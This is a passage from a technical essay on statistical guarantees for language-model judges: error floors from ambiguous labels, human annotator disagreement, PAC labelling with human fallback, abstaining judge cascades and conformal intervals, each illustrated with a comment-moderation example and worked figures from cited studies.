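Anahtarci first tried this version with r = 3 answers and ξ = 0.05. With two labels, the last term is 4·exp(−0.015), or 3.94. An error in a share can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous whatever the judge answers. Reducing the term to 0.05 requires exp(−0.005r) to be at most 0.0125, so the operator needs 877 answers per comment. For 100 comments that is 87,700 answers, while an operator who can see the probabilities needs 100 calls.

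Collecting more answers per input does not reduce the middle term. The threshold table shows that 35 − 24 = 11 of the 100 inputs had a second-largest probability between 0.15 and 0.25, so κ(0.05) is about 0.11 for the Qwen judge. The operator must also establish an upper limit on κ, for example from a second sample, and allocate part of δ to it. Splitting δ = 0.10 equally makes the first term 0.136. The radius is then about 0.136 + 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.296, which exceeds the observed overlap of 0.29, so even 877 answers per input would certify no positive error floor. This calculation ignores the uncertainty in κ. In the actual run with three answers, the best available upper limit on κ was 1.

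A lower certificate can avoid the middle term. Only overcounting can make it false, so the operator can use a stricter cutoff and count a comment only if both labels have frequencies of at least τ + ξ. If only one label is admissible, the other has a probability below τ, and its frequency reaches τ + ξ with probability at most exp(−2rξ²). The overlap D* is therefore at least the counted share, minus Hoeffding's one-sided radius, minus exp(−2rξ²), however many comments lie near the threshold.

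For the Qwen judge, 24 of the 100 inputs had second-largest probabilities of at least 0.25. With 600 answers per input, exp(−2rξ²) is 0.05 and the certified floor would be about (0.24 − 0.107 − 0.05)/2 = 0.04. This calculation still requires 60,000 answers in total, but it gives a positive floor where the original formula gives zero.

### Sampled answers that don't match the probabilities

Anahtarci repeated the run with three answers per input using three random seeds. With r = 3 and τ = 0.20, an input counts as having two admissible labels whenever its three answers are not unanimous. Under P1, two seeds gave a large observed overlap, but the third gave 0.01, or one input in 100. Anahtarci suggests that this variation may largely reflect the small number of answers.

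That explanation seems insufficient. If an input's less likely label has a probability of at least 0.20, three independent answers disagree at least 48 percent of the time. If the answers had followed the first-token probabilities, the 29 inputs with overlap should have produced about 14 or more split results, and the chance of seeing at most one would be about one in six million.

Either the judge's generated answers came from different probabilities than those in the main audit, or the answers to different inputs were not independent. The second could happen if the software reused the same random numbers for every input. Either problem would violate the assumptions of the sampled certificate, which requires independent answers drawn from the audited probabilities. An operator who uses this certificate should first compare the two methods on an open model, where both are available.

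### Reading a zero certificate

An operator who gets a zero certificate should look for the cause, and sample size is the easiest to check. With 100 inputs and δ = 0.10, the published formula gives zero whenever 12 or fewer inputs are counted as having two admissible labels, so the two exact-rule controls could have had several such inputs and still certified zero. In the three-answer run, where the control rule labelled a text "LONG" if its length exceeded 10, up to 8 percent of inputs appeared to have two admissible labels. Anahtarci attributes this to sampling noise.

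The exact bound, by contrast, is positive if even one input has two admissible labels. With one such input in 100, it certifies a floor of 0.0005. It is also more informative when the count is zero. If none of 100 inputs has two admissible labels, D* is at most 2.3 percent with 90 percent confidence, so the operator can rule out a large overlap for that judge, prompt and threshold.

This upper limit still concerns only the judge's probabilities. A judge may give negligible probability to a reading that the designer holds, the "ambiguity collapse" that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe. Comparing several judges can reveal this if they settle on different readings. Anahtarci points out that they may also settle on the same one, and then every audit certifies zero.

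Token probabilities are harder to interpret when a judge writes out its reasoning before its verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tried to use them to find out whether a judge had seriously considered a verdict of "conflicting" before choosing another. The required format put the reasoning first, so the verdict's token probabilities only reflected the choice already made in the reasoning. A low probability for "conflicting" therefore did not show that the judge had never considered it.

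An audit of such a judge's verdict token would find almost no overlap, even if the reasoning led to each of the two verdicts in half of all runs. The operator would instead have to generate the whole answer many times for each comment and count the final verdicts, which would take as much computation as the sampled version.

### How far one audit goes

The evidence for a positive floor in a real judge comes from one preprint by a single author, who audited one small model and found overlap under one of two prompts on 100 synthetic inputs. No replication or published reply appears to exist as of October 2026. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) also studies rating criteria with several valid interpretations, but it does not measure overlap in a judge's probabilities or certify a floor.

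The theorem doesn't depend on this audit, but its practical importance depends on how common such overlap is. A larger judge might recognise more readings and divide its probability among them, or it might commit more firmly to one. A result from a three-billion-parameter model gives little reason to expect either. Anyone with an open-weight judge could repeat the audit on 1,000 ordinary comments, which would take 1,000 calls per prompt and reduce the published radius from 0.122 to 0.039. Running several paraphrases of the prompt on the same comments would show how often the floor disappears when the wording changes.

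## Whether the floor holds for readings that people would give

The 8.4 percent floor that Anahtarci certified for the Qwen judge is a worst case over all admissible labellings, including ones that treat sarcasm as an attack in one comment and as harmless in the next. A designer would normally apply one policy throughout, and the floor may differ if only consistent labellings count as candidate targets.

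In the ten-comment example, the policies "remove all sarcasm" and "allow all sarcasm" are enough to give the full floor of 0.2. But suppose all plausible designers would remove comments 3, 6 and 8 and differ only about comment 10. Their policies then disagree on 10 percent of comments, and the floor falls to 0.05 even though D* is still 0.4. The floor can also be higher than the value calculated from D*, if designers disagree about comments on which the judge is nearly certain.

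### A bound for written policies

Anahtarci represents a policy as a clause added to the instruction. The policy's labelling gives each comment the label to which the judge assigns the highest probability when that clause is in the prompt, so the judge, rather than a person, applies the policy. Let C be a finite set of policies, and let V(C) be the lowest worst-case risk over C that any learner can achieve with target-blind labels. The theorem uses two numbers to compare V(C) with V*, the exact floor over all admissible labellings.

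The number ζ is an upper limit on how often any policy in C picks an inadmissible label. The number η measures how evenly the policies cover the admissible labels. Each policy has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For a comment x, let m(x) be the largest total weight of policies that pick the same label. If the weight is spread evenly over the k(x) admissible labels, m(x) is 1/k(x). The number η is a nonnegative upper limit on the average of m(X) − 1/k(X).

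The theorem is

V* − η ≤ V(C) ≤ V* + ζ,

so the two floors differ by at most the larger of η and ζ.

The upper bound comes from the learner that guesses uniformly at random among the admissible labels. Its risk is V* under every admissible target. A policy in C picks inadmissible labels on at most a fraction ζ of comments, so the learner's risk under that policy is at most V* + ζ.

For the lower half, replace the die roll in the proof for V* with a random draw from the policies according to their weights. Any answer on comment x is then right with probability at most m(x), so the risk averaged over the policies is at least

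E[1 − m(X)] = V* − E[m(X) − 1/k(X)] ≥ V* − η,

and at least one policy gives a risk as high as the average.

With equal weights on "remove all sarcasm" and "allow all sarcasm", both η and ζ are 0 and V(C) equals V*. If the policies differ only on comment 10, m(x) is 1 instead of 1/2 on the other three ambiguous comments. Then η is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the lower bound is 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05, as before.

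### A narrow and a broad moderation policy

Anahtarci tested the theorem's conditions on two policies for the Qwen judge, with prompt P1 and τ = 0.20. The narrow policy removes only explicit threats, slurs and targeted abuse. The broad policy removes anything likely to escalate personal harm, including veiled harassment that uses no prohibited words.

The weights were chosen on the 100 inputs from the earlier audit, where one half for each policy was best. The bounds come from another 100 inputs, held out until then. The three bounds, one for η and one for each policy's rate of inadmissible labels, share δ = 0.10, so the radius is √(ln(3/δ)/(2N)) = 0.1304.

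| Quantity | Observed on 100 held-out inputs | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Average of m(X) − 1/k(X) | −0.28 | 0 (after raising a negative bound to zero) |
| Inadmissible labels, narrow policy | 0.24 | 0.3704 |
| Inadmissible labels, broad policy | 0.36 | 0.4904 |

The bound on ζ has to cover both policies, so it is 0.4904. With two labels, V* and V(C) both lie between 0 and 0.5, so a limit of 0.49 barely constrains their difference. Anahtarci concludes that the test does not transfer the positive certificate to these policies.

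That conclusion is right about using V* to estimate the policies' floor, but the proof still gives them one. Its lower half uses η but not ζ. Since the bound on η is 0, the floor for these two policies is at least V*, and so at least the 8.4 percent from the earlier audit. By a union bound, the combined failure probability is about 0.13.

The same test supports a much higher floor. The two-point bound applies to any pair of targets, whether or not their labels are admissible, and the two policies disagreed on 76 of the 100 held-out inputs. Subtracting the published audit's radius of 0.122 from 0.76 and halving the result gives 0.319. If the judge's labels are target-blind, every student trained on them has an expected error of at least 31.9 percent under one of the two policies.

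This is nearly four times the published floor because the judge's probabilities under P1 did not reflect most of the disagreement between the policies. Only about 20 of the held-out inputs had two admissible labels. On at least 56 others, only one label was admissible under P1 but the policies gave different labels, so one of them was inadmissible. These inputs explain both the large ζ and the negative average in the table.

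The 31.9 percent figure is still weak evidence about people. Anahtarci wrote the two clauses independently of the judge's probabilities, but no one has validated them as policies that designers hold. The judge may also apply them crudely, and its sampled answers never varied under P2. If it allowed nearly everything under the narrow policy and removed nearly everything under the broad one, the rate of disagreement would also be high. People could check this by labelling the same inputs under each policy.

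### Collecting policies from people

Anahtarci proposes a larger test that begins with at least five policies from annotators or policy documents, collected without reference to any model's output. The researcher then freezes the clauses, prompt template, sample sizes, τ, δ and analysis code, and registers hashes of them (short codes that would reveal any later change) before the first call to the model. The researcher sets the weights using one sample and computes the bounds on a held-out sample. Policies with many inadmissible labels stay in the results.

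With K policies there are K + 1 bounds, and the radius for N held-out inputs is √(ln((K + 1)/δ)/(2N)). For five policies, 100 inputs and δ = 0.10, the radius is 0.143, so the bound on ζ could not be below 14.3 percent even if no policy picked an inadmissible label. Lowering it to 5 percent would take at least 819 inputs. The exact binomial bound would be tighter, at 4.0 percent after no violations in 100 inputs.

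Under the protocol, the test counts as informative only if η and ζ are both small. A small η with a large ζ would still establish a floor for the policies, so the researcher should report the lower bound separately. The judge applies the policies, but the people who supplied them could also label some of the held-out inputs. Comparing the two sets of labels would show how far the judge's version of each policy departs from theirs.

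### A hundred annotators per item

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) measured how people disagree on another task, judging whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, introduced in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, has 100 annotations for each of 3,113 sentence pairs from two standard datasets, SNLI and MNLI. They found high disagreement on a noticeable number of pairs. The best models of the time were almost always right where people agreed and barely better than chance where agreement was low.

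Anahtarci applied the floor calculation to these annotations, replacing the judge's probability for each label with the share of annotators who chose it. At τ = 0.20, a label is admissible if at least a fifth of the annotators chose it. The certificates in the table use δ = 0.10.

| | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 1,514 | 1,599 |
| Two or more admissible labels (D*) | 52% | 75% |
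| Three admissible labels | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| Observed D*/2 | 0.261 | 0.376 |
| Observed V* | 0.263 | 0.386 |
| Floor certified from D* | 0.245 | 0.361 |
| Floor certified from V* | 0.242 | 0.366 |

The certificate is the larger of the last two figures in each column, so it is 0.245 for SNLI and 0.366 for MNLI. Using V* helps only on MNLI, where enough pairs have three admissible labels to offset the larger radius of V*.

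The calculation shows that the formulas work on real three-label data. It used no language model, so it can't test the judge or show whether a judge's probabilities reflect human disagreement. It also doesn't solve the problem of consistency. On every pair, f₊ follows the largest group of annotators, and f₋ follows the second largest where that group is big enough. Perhaps no annotator would label all the pairs in either way.

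The lower half of the policy theorem gives a floor on a student's error when the target is the labelling that one annotator, drawn at random from the pool, would give to all the pairs. Where two labels each have at least 20 percent support, any answer is wrong for at least 20 percent of annotators. The student's error, averaged over annotators, is therefore at least 0.2 × D*. The table's certificates use lower limits on D* of 0.490 for SNLI and 0.721 for MNLI, which give floors of 9.8 percent and 14.4 percent.

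These floors are less than half the published ones, but they hold regardless of how each annotator's labels on different pairs are related. They assume that the annotators for each pair are a random sample from one pool, and they treat careless mistakes as part of an annotator's policy.

### When people would accept either label

The annotator floors also assume that someone who chooses one label considers the others wrong. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an early version of their paper on rating indeterminacy, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when this is false. They distinguish a forced choice, where a rater must pick one option, from a *response set*, where the rater picks every option that seems reasonable.

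Suppose raters must choose one label for a sarcastic comment, and 60 percent choose "remove" while 40 percent choose "allow". These choices don't show whether raters would also accept the other label. If each group considers the other's label wrong, any answer the student gives is wrong for at least 40 percent of raters. If every rater would accept both labels, neither answer is an error and the comment adds nothing to the floor.

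Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters make no mistakes, forced choices determine the distribution of response sets only when the options cover every possible response set. For a yes-or-no question, adding "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable is enough. Without such an option, we can't determine from the share of raters choosing each label how much of the floor comes from real disagreement.

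The difference also affects which judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial language models as judges on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments with human toxicity ratings. Raters had to choose one label, so the researchers introduced β, the probability that a rater who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of raters would accept that label, and measured how often each judge made the same decision.

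| β | Claude Sonnet 3.5, chosen for agreement with the majority label | Best of the five judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

At β = 0.3, choosing the judge by majority agreement loses 0.29 of a possible 0.84, or about 34 percent. Mistral Small, the best judge at that value, matched only 6 percent of the decisions at β = 0 and all of them at β = 0.4. Nobody measured β, so these results can't identify the best judge, but they show how much the choice could depend on β. In the final version of the paper, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues report that standard validation chose judges up to 31 percent worse than those chosen by their response-set method.

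Human-labelled samples are affected too. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, a decision based on one rating per item differed from the whole rater population's decision on 30 percent of items. An operator who has one person label each of 200 comments may therefore be measuring error against those individuals rather than the target. Collecting three ratings per item improved the choice of judge more than any other change they simulated, but one rating did as well as three when the options covered every response set.

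Response sets would also give the operator a better floor. For each comment, the operator finds the label that the fewest raters exclude and records the share who exclude it. If the target is the view of a randomly drawn rater and the judge's labels are target-blind, the average of these shares is a lower limit on the student's error. A comment adds nothing to this limit if there is a label that every rater accepts, even if many raters would also accept another.

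## Accepting the judge's labels only where they have been shown reliable

So far the website's operator has used the judge's labels on every comment or on none. But a judge that is wrong on 6 percent of all comments may be almost always right on the ones it is most confident about. The operator can keep the judge's labels on these comments and either have people label the rest or leave them undecided. The operator can use a human-labelled sample to determine how confident the judge has to be for its labels to be kept.

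### Labelling 10,000 comments

Suppose the operator wants labels for 10,000 comments and will tolerate at most 200 wrong ones, or 2 percent. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, describe a procedure that keeps within such a limit with probability at least 1 − δ. The judge gives each comment a label and a confidence. Above a threshold the judge's label stands, and below it a person labels the comment. If ε is the tolerated share of wrong labels, the guarantee is

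P[share of wrong labels in the finished dataset ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

The comments, their target labels and the judge's answers are fixed, so the only randomness is in which comments people label to set the threshold. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) calls this a dataset-level guarantee, which covers only these 10,000 comments. The guarantee relies on the untested assumption that people supply the target's labels.

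In the example, people label a random sample of 500 comments. For each confidence level, the operator counts the judge's errors on the sampled comments at or above that level and computes an exact binomial bound at δ = 0.05.

| Judge's confidence | Comments accepted | Judge's errors in the sample | Bound on errors as a share of all comments | Bound on error rate among accepted comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
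| 99 or more | 4,000 | 1 of 200 | 0.95% | 2.35% |
| 95 or more | 6,000 | 2 of 300 | 1.25% | 2.08% |
| 90 or more | 7,000 | 4 of 350 | 1.82% | 2.60% |
| 80 or more | 8,000 | 8 of 400 | 2.87% | 3.58% |
| Any | 10,000 | 30 of 500 | 8.05% | 8.05% |

The operator works down the table and stops when the bound in the fourth column exceeds 2 percent, so the threshold is 90. That column divides the errors by all 500 sampled comments because the tolerance applies to the whole dataset. The operator keeps the judge's labels on 7,000 comments, except for the 350 that people have already labelled. People label the other 3,000, of which 150 were in the sample. This takes 3,350 human labels instead of 10,000, and at most 182 of the final labels are wrong, with 95 percent confidence.

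The sample needs at least 149 comments. With fewer, the bound stays above 2 percent even if the judge makes no errors, so people have to label everything.

### Why the choice of threshold costs nothing

The operator tried several thresholds on one sample and kept the lowest one that passed. Testing several thresholds this way would normally require dividing δ among them, but Candès and colleagues avoid this because the number of accepted errors never decreases as the threshold falls.

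Going down the table, there is a first level at which the judge's accepted labels actually contain more than 200 errors. The finished dataset can exceed the limit only if the operator accepts this level or a lower one. In either case, the operator must have computed a bound of 2 percent or less at this level, although the true share is above 2 percent. The level depends on the data and not on the sample, so the probability that the bound is false there is at most δ.

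Dividing δ among the five levels would have raised the bound at level 90 from 1.82 to 2.30 percent. The operator would then have stopped at level 95, and people would have had to label another 1,000 comments, minus those already in the sample. Candès and colleagues compare their argument to that for *risk-controlling prediction sets*, an earlier method that adjusts a single threshold until an upper bound on a loss meets its target.

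### How many labels the method saved

Candès and colleagues tested the procedure on three text datasets, using GPT-4o's labels and its stated confidence in each. They set ε and δ to 0.05 and ran each experiment 1,000 times. For their method, the table gives the 95th percentile of the error across runs. For comparison, they accepted every label for which GPT-4o's stated uncertainty was below 10 percent.

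| Task | GPT-4o's error on all items | Expert labels saved | Error | Saved with fixed cutoff | Error with fixed cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% | 17.8% | 3.0% |
| Stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 4.6% | 62.5% | 10.1% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 3.8% | 50.4% | 7.1% |

The fixed cutoff met the 5 percent limit on one dataset and exceeded it on the other two, and an operator without human labels could not have known on which datasets it would fail. The certified savings are modest because the stated confidences were a poor guide to which labels were correct. On the misinformation task, GPT-4o was right on 81.4 percent of items. Scores that ranked every correct label above every wrong one would have allowed savings of about 86 percent, which includes the correct labels and the tolerated errors.

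Using two judges saved more expert labels than using one. On the articles, Candès and colleagues trained a model on a small labelled set to choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article and to estimate the uncertainty. This saved 41.6 percent of the labels, compared with 13.8 percent with GPT-4o alone and 8.4 percent with Claude alone.

These experiments used the betting bound of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. For continuous labels, Candès and colleagues used a central-limit bound, which has no finite-sample guarantee. On protein structures with a tolerance of 0.36, 95 percent of runs had an error of at most 0.367, so slightly more than 5 percent exceeded the tolerance.

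### Certifying only the accepted judgments

In the 10,000-comment example, the 3,000 comments that people label count as correct, so the judge is allowed more errors on the other 7,000. An operator who instead leaves comments undecided when the judge abstains needs a bound on the error rate among accepted comments, which is in the table's last column.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, certify this rate for judges that choose the better of two responses. On the website, the responses could be two drafted replies to the same user. The target is the choice of most human annotators. Let c(X) be the judge's confidence and λ the threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ over the human-labelled sample,

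P[judge's choice = majority choice | c(X) ≥ λ] ≥ 1 − ε.

The judge and its prompt are fixed, and the sample must come from the same distribution as the later comparisons.

The monotonicity argument for PAC labels no longer works, because lowering the threshold can either raise or lower the error rate among accepted items. Jung and colleagues use *fixed-sequence testing* instead. The operator orders the thresholds before seeing any human labels, usually from the strictest down. At each threshold, the operator computes the exact bound using the full δ, continues to the next if the bound is at most ε, and stops at the first failure. The operator then uses the last threshold that passed.

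Suppose the chosen threshold is bad, meaning that its true error rate exceeds ε. Then the operator must have passed the first bad threshold on the list. That threshold depends on the judge and the stream but not on the sample, so the probability of passing it is at most δ. Jung and colleagues' written proof omits this argument and goes directly from the bound for a fixed threshold to the chosen one.

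The certificate is also valid when higher confidence doesn't mean better agreement. Jung and colleagues test thresholds from highest to lowest because disagreement tends to increase as the threshold falls. If it doesn't, the operator may stop too early and accept fewer items.

With a tolerance of 3 percent, the thresholds of 99, 95 and 90 in the table pass, and the operator stops at 80. With a tolerance of 2.2 percent, the operator stops immediately because the bound at 99 is 2.35 percent, even though 95 would have passed. The bound at 99 is higher partly because fewer sampled comments reach it. An operator should therefore start at a threshold that enough comments will reach, and can choose it using the judge's confidences on separate, unlabelled comments.

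### What happens without a fixed order

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses two uncertainty thresholds. The judge first checks from memory whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If its uncertainty is above the first threshold, it searches the web and judges again, and if its uncertainty is then above the second, it abstains. The method tries every pair of thresholds on the labelled sample and, among the pairs whose exact bound is at most ε, keeps the one that accepts the most answers.

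Their proof covers a pair fixed in advance, but the search tests many pairs, which makes a bad one more likely to pass by chance. They therefore also report a variant that divides δ among all the pairs, which can require many more accepted answers. If each uncertainty score takes 500 different values, there are 250,000 pairs. Certifying an error rate below 10 percent at a joint δ of 0.05 then takes 147 accepted answers without an error, compared with 29 for a single pair. An operator could avoid the division by fixing one path through the pairs beforehand and testing along it, but might miss a better pair elsewhere.

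### Passing hard cases to a stronger judge

Jung and colleagues also arrange judges in a cascade. A cheap model judges first, and a stronger one judges the comparisons on which the first abstains. The operator sets each judge's threshold using only the labelled comparisons that earlier judges left undecided. With three judges, each threshold is allowed a failure probability of δ/3. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the judges' error rates on the comparisons they accept, so if all three are at most ε, the cascade's is too.

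In their main test, Jung and colleagues had the judges compare summaries of Reddit posts. They used 500 labelled comparisons, a target of 90 percent agreement and δ = 0.10, and repeated the test with 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Comparisons accepted | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence of at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
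| GPT-4, threshold from observed error alone | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with fixed-sequence testing | 55.7% | 90.8% |

A threshold chosen from the observed error, without a radius, missed the target in about half the runs. The certified cascade accepted almost as many comparisons. Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, the two cheaper judges, made 56.5 percent of its decisions.

In practice the operator may have labels only for replies from older assistants. Jung and colleagues tested this case on chatbot conversations by setting the thresholds on replies from some models and judging replies from others. The cascade still met its target in more than 90 percent of runs, for every target from 70 to 90 percent. This is encouraging, but it comes from one dataset, and the theorem doesn't cover a change in the models being judged.

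### Choosing the best of ten responses

When a judge picks the best of ten responses, it may spread its probability over several good ones, so a low top probability doesn't necessarily mean a poor choice. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore have the judge first narrow the ten responses to a shortlist and then either pick one or abstain.

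The shortlist comes from *conformal prediction*, a method for building sets or intervals that contain the right answer with a chosen probability. For each labelled question, the operator records where the judge ranked the response that people preferred. With 1,500 labelled questions and a 90 percent target, the operator sorts these ranks and takes the 1,351st smallest. If that rank is 3, the shortlist for every new question is the judge's top three.

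The method needs only *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the questions carries no information. The new question is then equally likely to take any place when all 1,501 are sorted by rank. Its preferred response is on the shortlist with probability at least 1,351/1,501, or just over 90 percent.

The second stage measures the judge's confidence as the gap between the score of its chosen response and the next-best score on the shortlist. Fixed-sequence testing uses only labelled questions whose preferred response made the shortlist. It finds a threshold for the gap and bounds the error rate at that threshold at 10 percent. Multiplying the targets for the two stages gives an overall target of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent agreement.

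The multiplication also assumes that the shortlist omits the preferred response no more often on accepted questions than on questions in general. Li and colleagues give data that support this assumption, but the certificate doesn't include a test of it. An operator could avoid the assumption by directly bounding the rate of wrong final choices among accepted questions at 19 percent, counting those where the shortlist omitted the preferred response. The labelled questions already provide the data needed for this, but the shortlist's length should be fixed in advance or chosen using a separate sample.

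Li and colleagues tested questions with ten responses each on four datasets, with δ = 0.10. Their strongest judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with people on 54 to 60 percent of questions when it could not abstain. With the two-stage method and the best confidence score, it accepted 64 to 72 percent of questions and met the 81 percent target in 95 to 97 percent of runs. With the same score but no shortlist, it accepted 50 to 58 percent and met the target in 72 to 79 percent of runs.

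Li and colleagues say the single-stage failures occurred because confidence no longer rose steadily with agreement. But fixed-sequence testing is valid without that pattern, so something else must have contributed. Chance variation in the test questions could explain some misses.

Some of the reported figures also conflict. For Llama-3-8B on chatbot conversations, single-stage agreement averaged 74 percent with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, yet it reportedly reached 81 percent in 47.6 percent of runs. With that average and spread, at most about 13 percent of runs could have reached 81 percent. The advantage over a single stage therefore needs independent confirmation.

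### Intervals around a judge's score

Conformal prediction can also put an interval around a numerical grade. Suppose the judge grades drafted replies from 1 to 5, and people have graded 100 of them. The operator computes the absolute difference between the judge's grade and the human grade for each of these drafts and takes the 91st smallest. If it is 1.2, the interval for a new draft runs from 1.2 below the judge's grade to 1.2 above it. By the same ranking argument, this interval contains the human grade with probability at least 91/101, or 90.1 percent.

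Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared nine more elaborate versions, which vary the interval's width using the probabilities the judge gives each possible grade. Their data included 1,600 graded summaries, half of them for calibration. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the method they considered best overall produced intervals averaging 0.69 points wide for consistency and 2.62 for coherence. These intervals contained 91 and 90 percent of the human grades, respectively. The scale is only four points wide, so the intervals for coherence often rule out little.

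On four reasoning datasets of about 200 items each, the same method covered only 84 to 86 percent, averaged over 30 random splits, against a target of 90 percent. The conformal guarantee holds on average at any sample size, and random splitting makes the items exchangeable. The shortfall therefore suggests a problem in how the methods were fitted or implemented, rather than poor calibration from small samples, as Sheng and colleagues suggest. The same items may have been used both to fit the interval method and to calibrate it.

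Extending the intervals to the nearest possible grades, so that 2.2 to 3.9 became 2 to 4, raised coverage to between 87 and 90 percent. The correction is sensible for a scale of separate grades, and it can't reduce coverage.

### Average coverage and coverage at confidence 1 − δ

The 90 percent in a conformal guarantee is an average over both the new draft and the human-labelled sample, so the intervals from one particular sample may cover more or less than 90 percent of future drafts. An operator draws one sample, computes one margin and then uses it on thousands of drafts, so the coverage of that margin matters more than the average.

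If the differences are continuous, the coverage achieved with a sample of 100 labelled drafts follows a beta distribution with parameters 91 and 10. Its mean is 90.1 percent and its standard deviation is 3.0 percentage points. Coverage is below 90 percent for 45 percent of such samples and below 85 percent for 5.5 percent. Reducing the standard deviation to one point takes about 900 labelled drafts.

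An operator who wants at least 90 percent coverage with probability 1 − δ has to choose a larger margin. At δ = 0.05, the smallest difference that suffices is the 96th smallest, since the 95th falls just short. The resulting intervals are wider than the usual conformal ones and have average coverage of 95 percent. This version is a certificate in the same sense as the other bounds, while the usual version controls only average coverage.

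A guarantee for an abstaining judge can hold with high probability over the human-labelled sample or only on average. Jung and colleagues' bound holds for at least a share 1 − δ of samples. *SCOPE* (2026), which also compares pairs of responses, bounds the expected share of wrong judgments among those it accepts. Li and colleagues' shortlist guarantees coverage only on average, but with 1,500 labelled questions the standard deviation of coverage across samples is at most about 0.8 percentage points.

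Under either kind of coverage, an operator who accepts only the drafts with narrow intervals cannot assume that 90 percent of those intervals contain the human grade. If 40 percent of all intervals are narrow and 78 percent of those contain the human grade, while 98 percent of the wide ones do, overall coverage is still 90 percent. To accept drafts by interval width, the operator should treat the width as a confidence score and test thresholds for it in a fixed order.

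### When the judge's confidence is poor

These certificates remain valid when the judge's confidence scores are poor, but a larger share of comments goes to people. Suppose the judge in the 10,000-comment example still made 30 errors on the sample, but its confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. The operator can accept comments until the fifth error in the sample, which on average would come after about 16 percent of comments instead of 70. The loss would be greater for an abstaining judge. Its error rate would be about 6 percent at every threshold, so with a tolerance of 3 percent it would almost always have to abstain on every comment.

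Improving the scores can recover some of this loss. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4's own probabilities overstated its agreement with people. They instead gave the judge a few example preferences from each of five annotators in turn and averaged its answers, which takes five calls for each comparison. On one dataset of chatbot responses, this reduced the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 0.217 to 0.095.

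Candès and colleagues grouped news articles by the political leaning of their source and corrected GPT-4o's confidence separately in each of five groups. This raised the saving in expert labels from 13.7 to 16.7 percent. The operator has to make such corrections before drawing the sample that sets the threshold, or base them on labels outside that sample.

If the judge gives every label the same confidence, no correction based on confidence alone can help, because the operator can only accept all of the labels or none.

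### Errors concentrated in one group

A limit on the total number of errors allows all of them to fall on one kind of comment. Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the model has high confidence on one group but is always wrong, and has low confidence on another but is always right. They use it to show how people's time is wasted on the second group, but it also shows how the limit can fail to protect a small group. If the first group makes up 1 percent of the 10,000 comments, the operator may accept 100 labels that are all wrong and still stay within the limit of 200.

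The operator can certify a group separately, but only with enough labels from that group. If 5 percent of comments are sarcastic, a random sample of 500 contains about 25 of them. Even if the judge labels all 25 correctly, the exact bound on its error rate for sarcastic comments is 11.3 percent. Sampling sarcastic comments more heavily would help if the operator can identify them.

This also matters for a student model trained on the finished dataset, since it can learn the judge's repeated mistakes. People have replaced the judge's low-confidence labels, so its remaining errors are in the high-confidence ones.

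### Agreement with people who may be wrong

Jung and colleagues certify agreement with the majority of annotators. In one of their examples, the question was who Nikola Tesla was. One answer was "A great electrical engineer", and the other was longer but repeatedly referred to Tesla as "she". All the annotators preferred the longer answer, and so did Mistral-7B, so this counts as a correct judgment under the certificate. Li and colleagues warn that guarantees of this kind do not certify correctness.

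A majority can also be narrow, as in another of Jung and colleagues' examples, where the judge accepted a comparison of summaries on which only 60 percent of annotators agreed. Still, the cascade tended to leave disputed cases undecided. On chatbot conversations, an average of 90 percent of annotators sided with the majority for accepted comparisons, compared with 82 percent for the others.

Badshah and colleagues aim for factual correctness instead, but they still need a way to decide which answers are correct. They compare each answer with a reference answer in three ways: by exact match, by shared words, and by asking another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, whether the two mean the same. Exact matching can reject a correct answer that uses different words. When Qwen supplies the labels, the certificate bounds how often the judge disagrees with Qwen, so a mistake that both models make is counted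 as a correct verdict.

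## Certifying a fine-tuned judge on its own training data

An operator whose judge makes too many mistakes can also retrain it. Suppose the operator uses 10,000 human-labelled comments to fine-tune an open safety model to follow the website's own rule. The operator wants an upper certificate for the new judge without paying for more labels, but has already used all the labelled comments for training.

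### Why a low training error proves little

A judge could store all 10,000 comments with their labels and answer "allow" to everything else. Its training error would be zero, but it would miss every new personal attack. Hoeffding's inequality and the exact bound don't rule this out, because the judge is chosen using the sample. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* that neural networks can fit even randomly labelled data. A perfect training score is therefore possible even when there is nothing to learn.

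A union bound can cover training if the operator divides δ among all the judges that training could have produced. Equal shares don't work for a large network, which has far too many possible settings, but the shares can be unequal as long as the operator fixes them before seeing the data.

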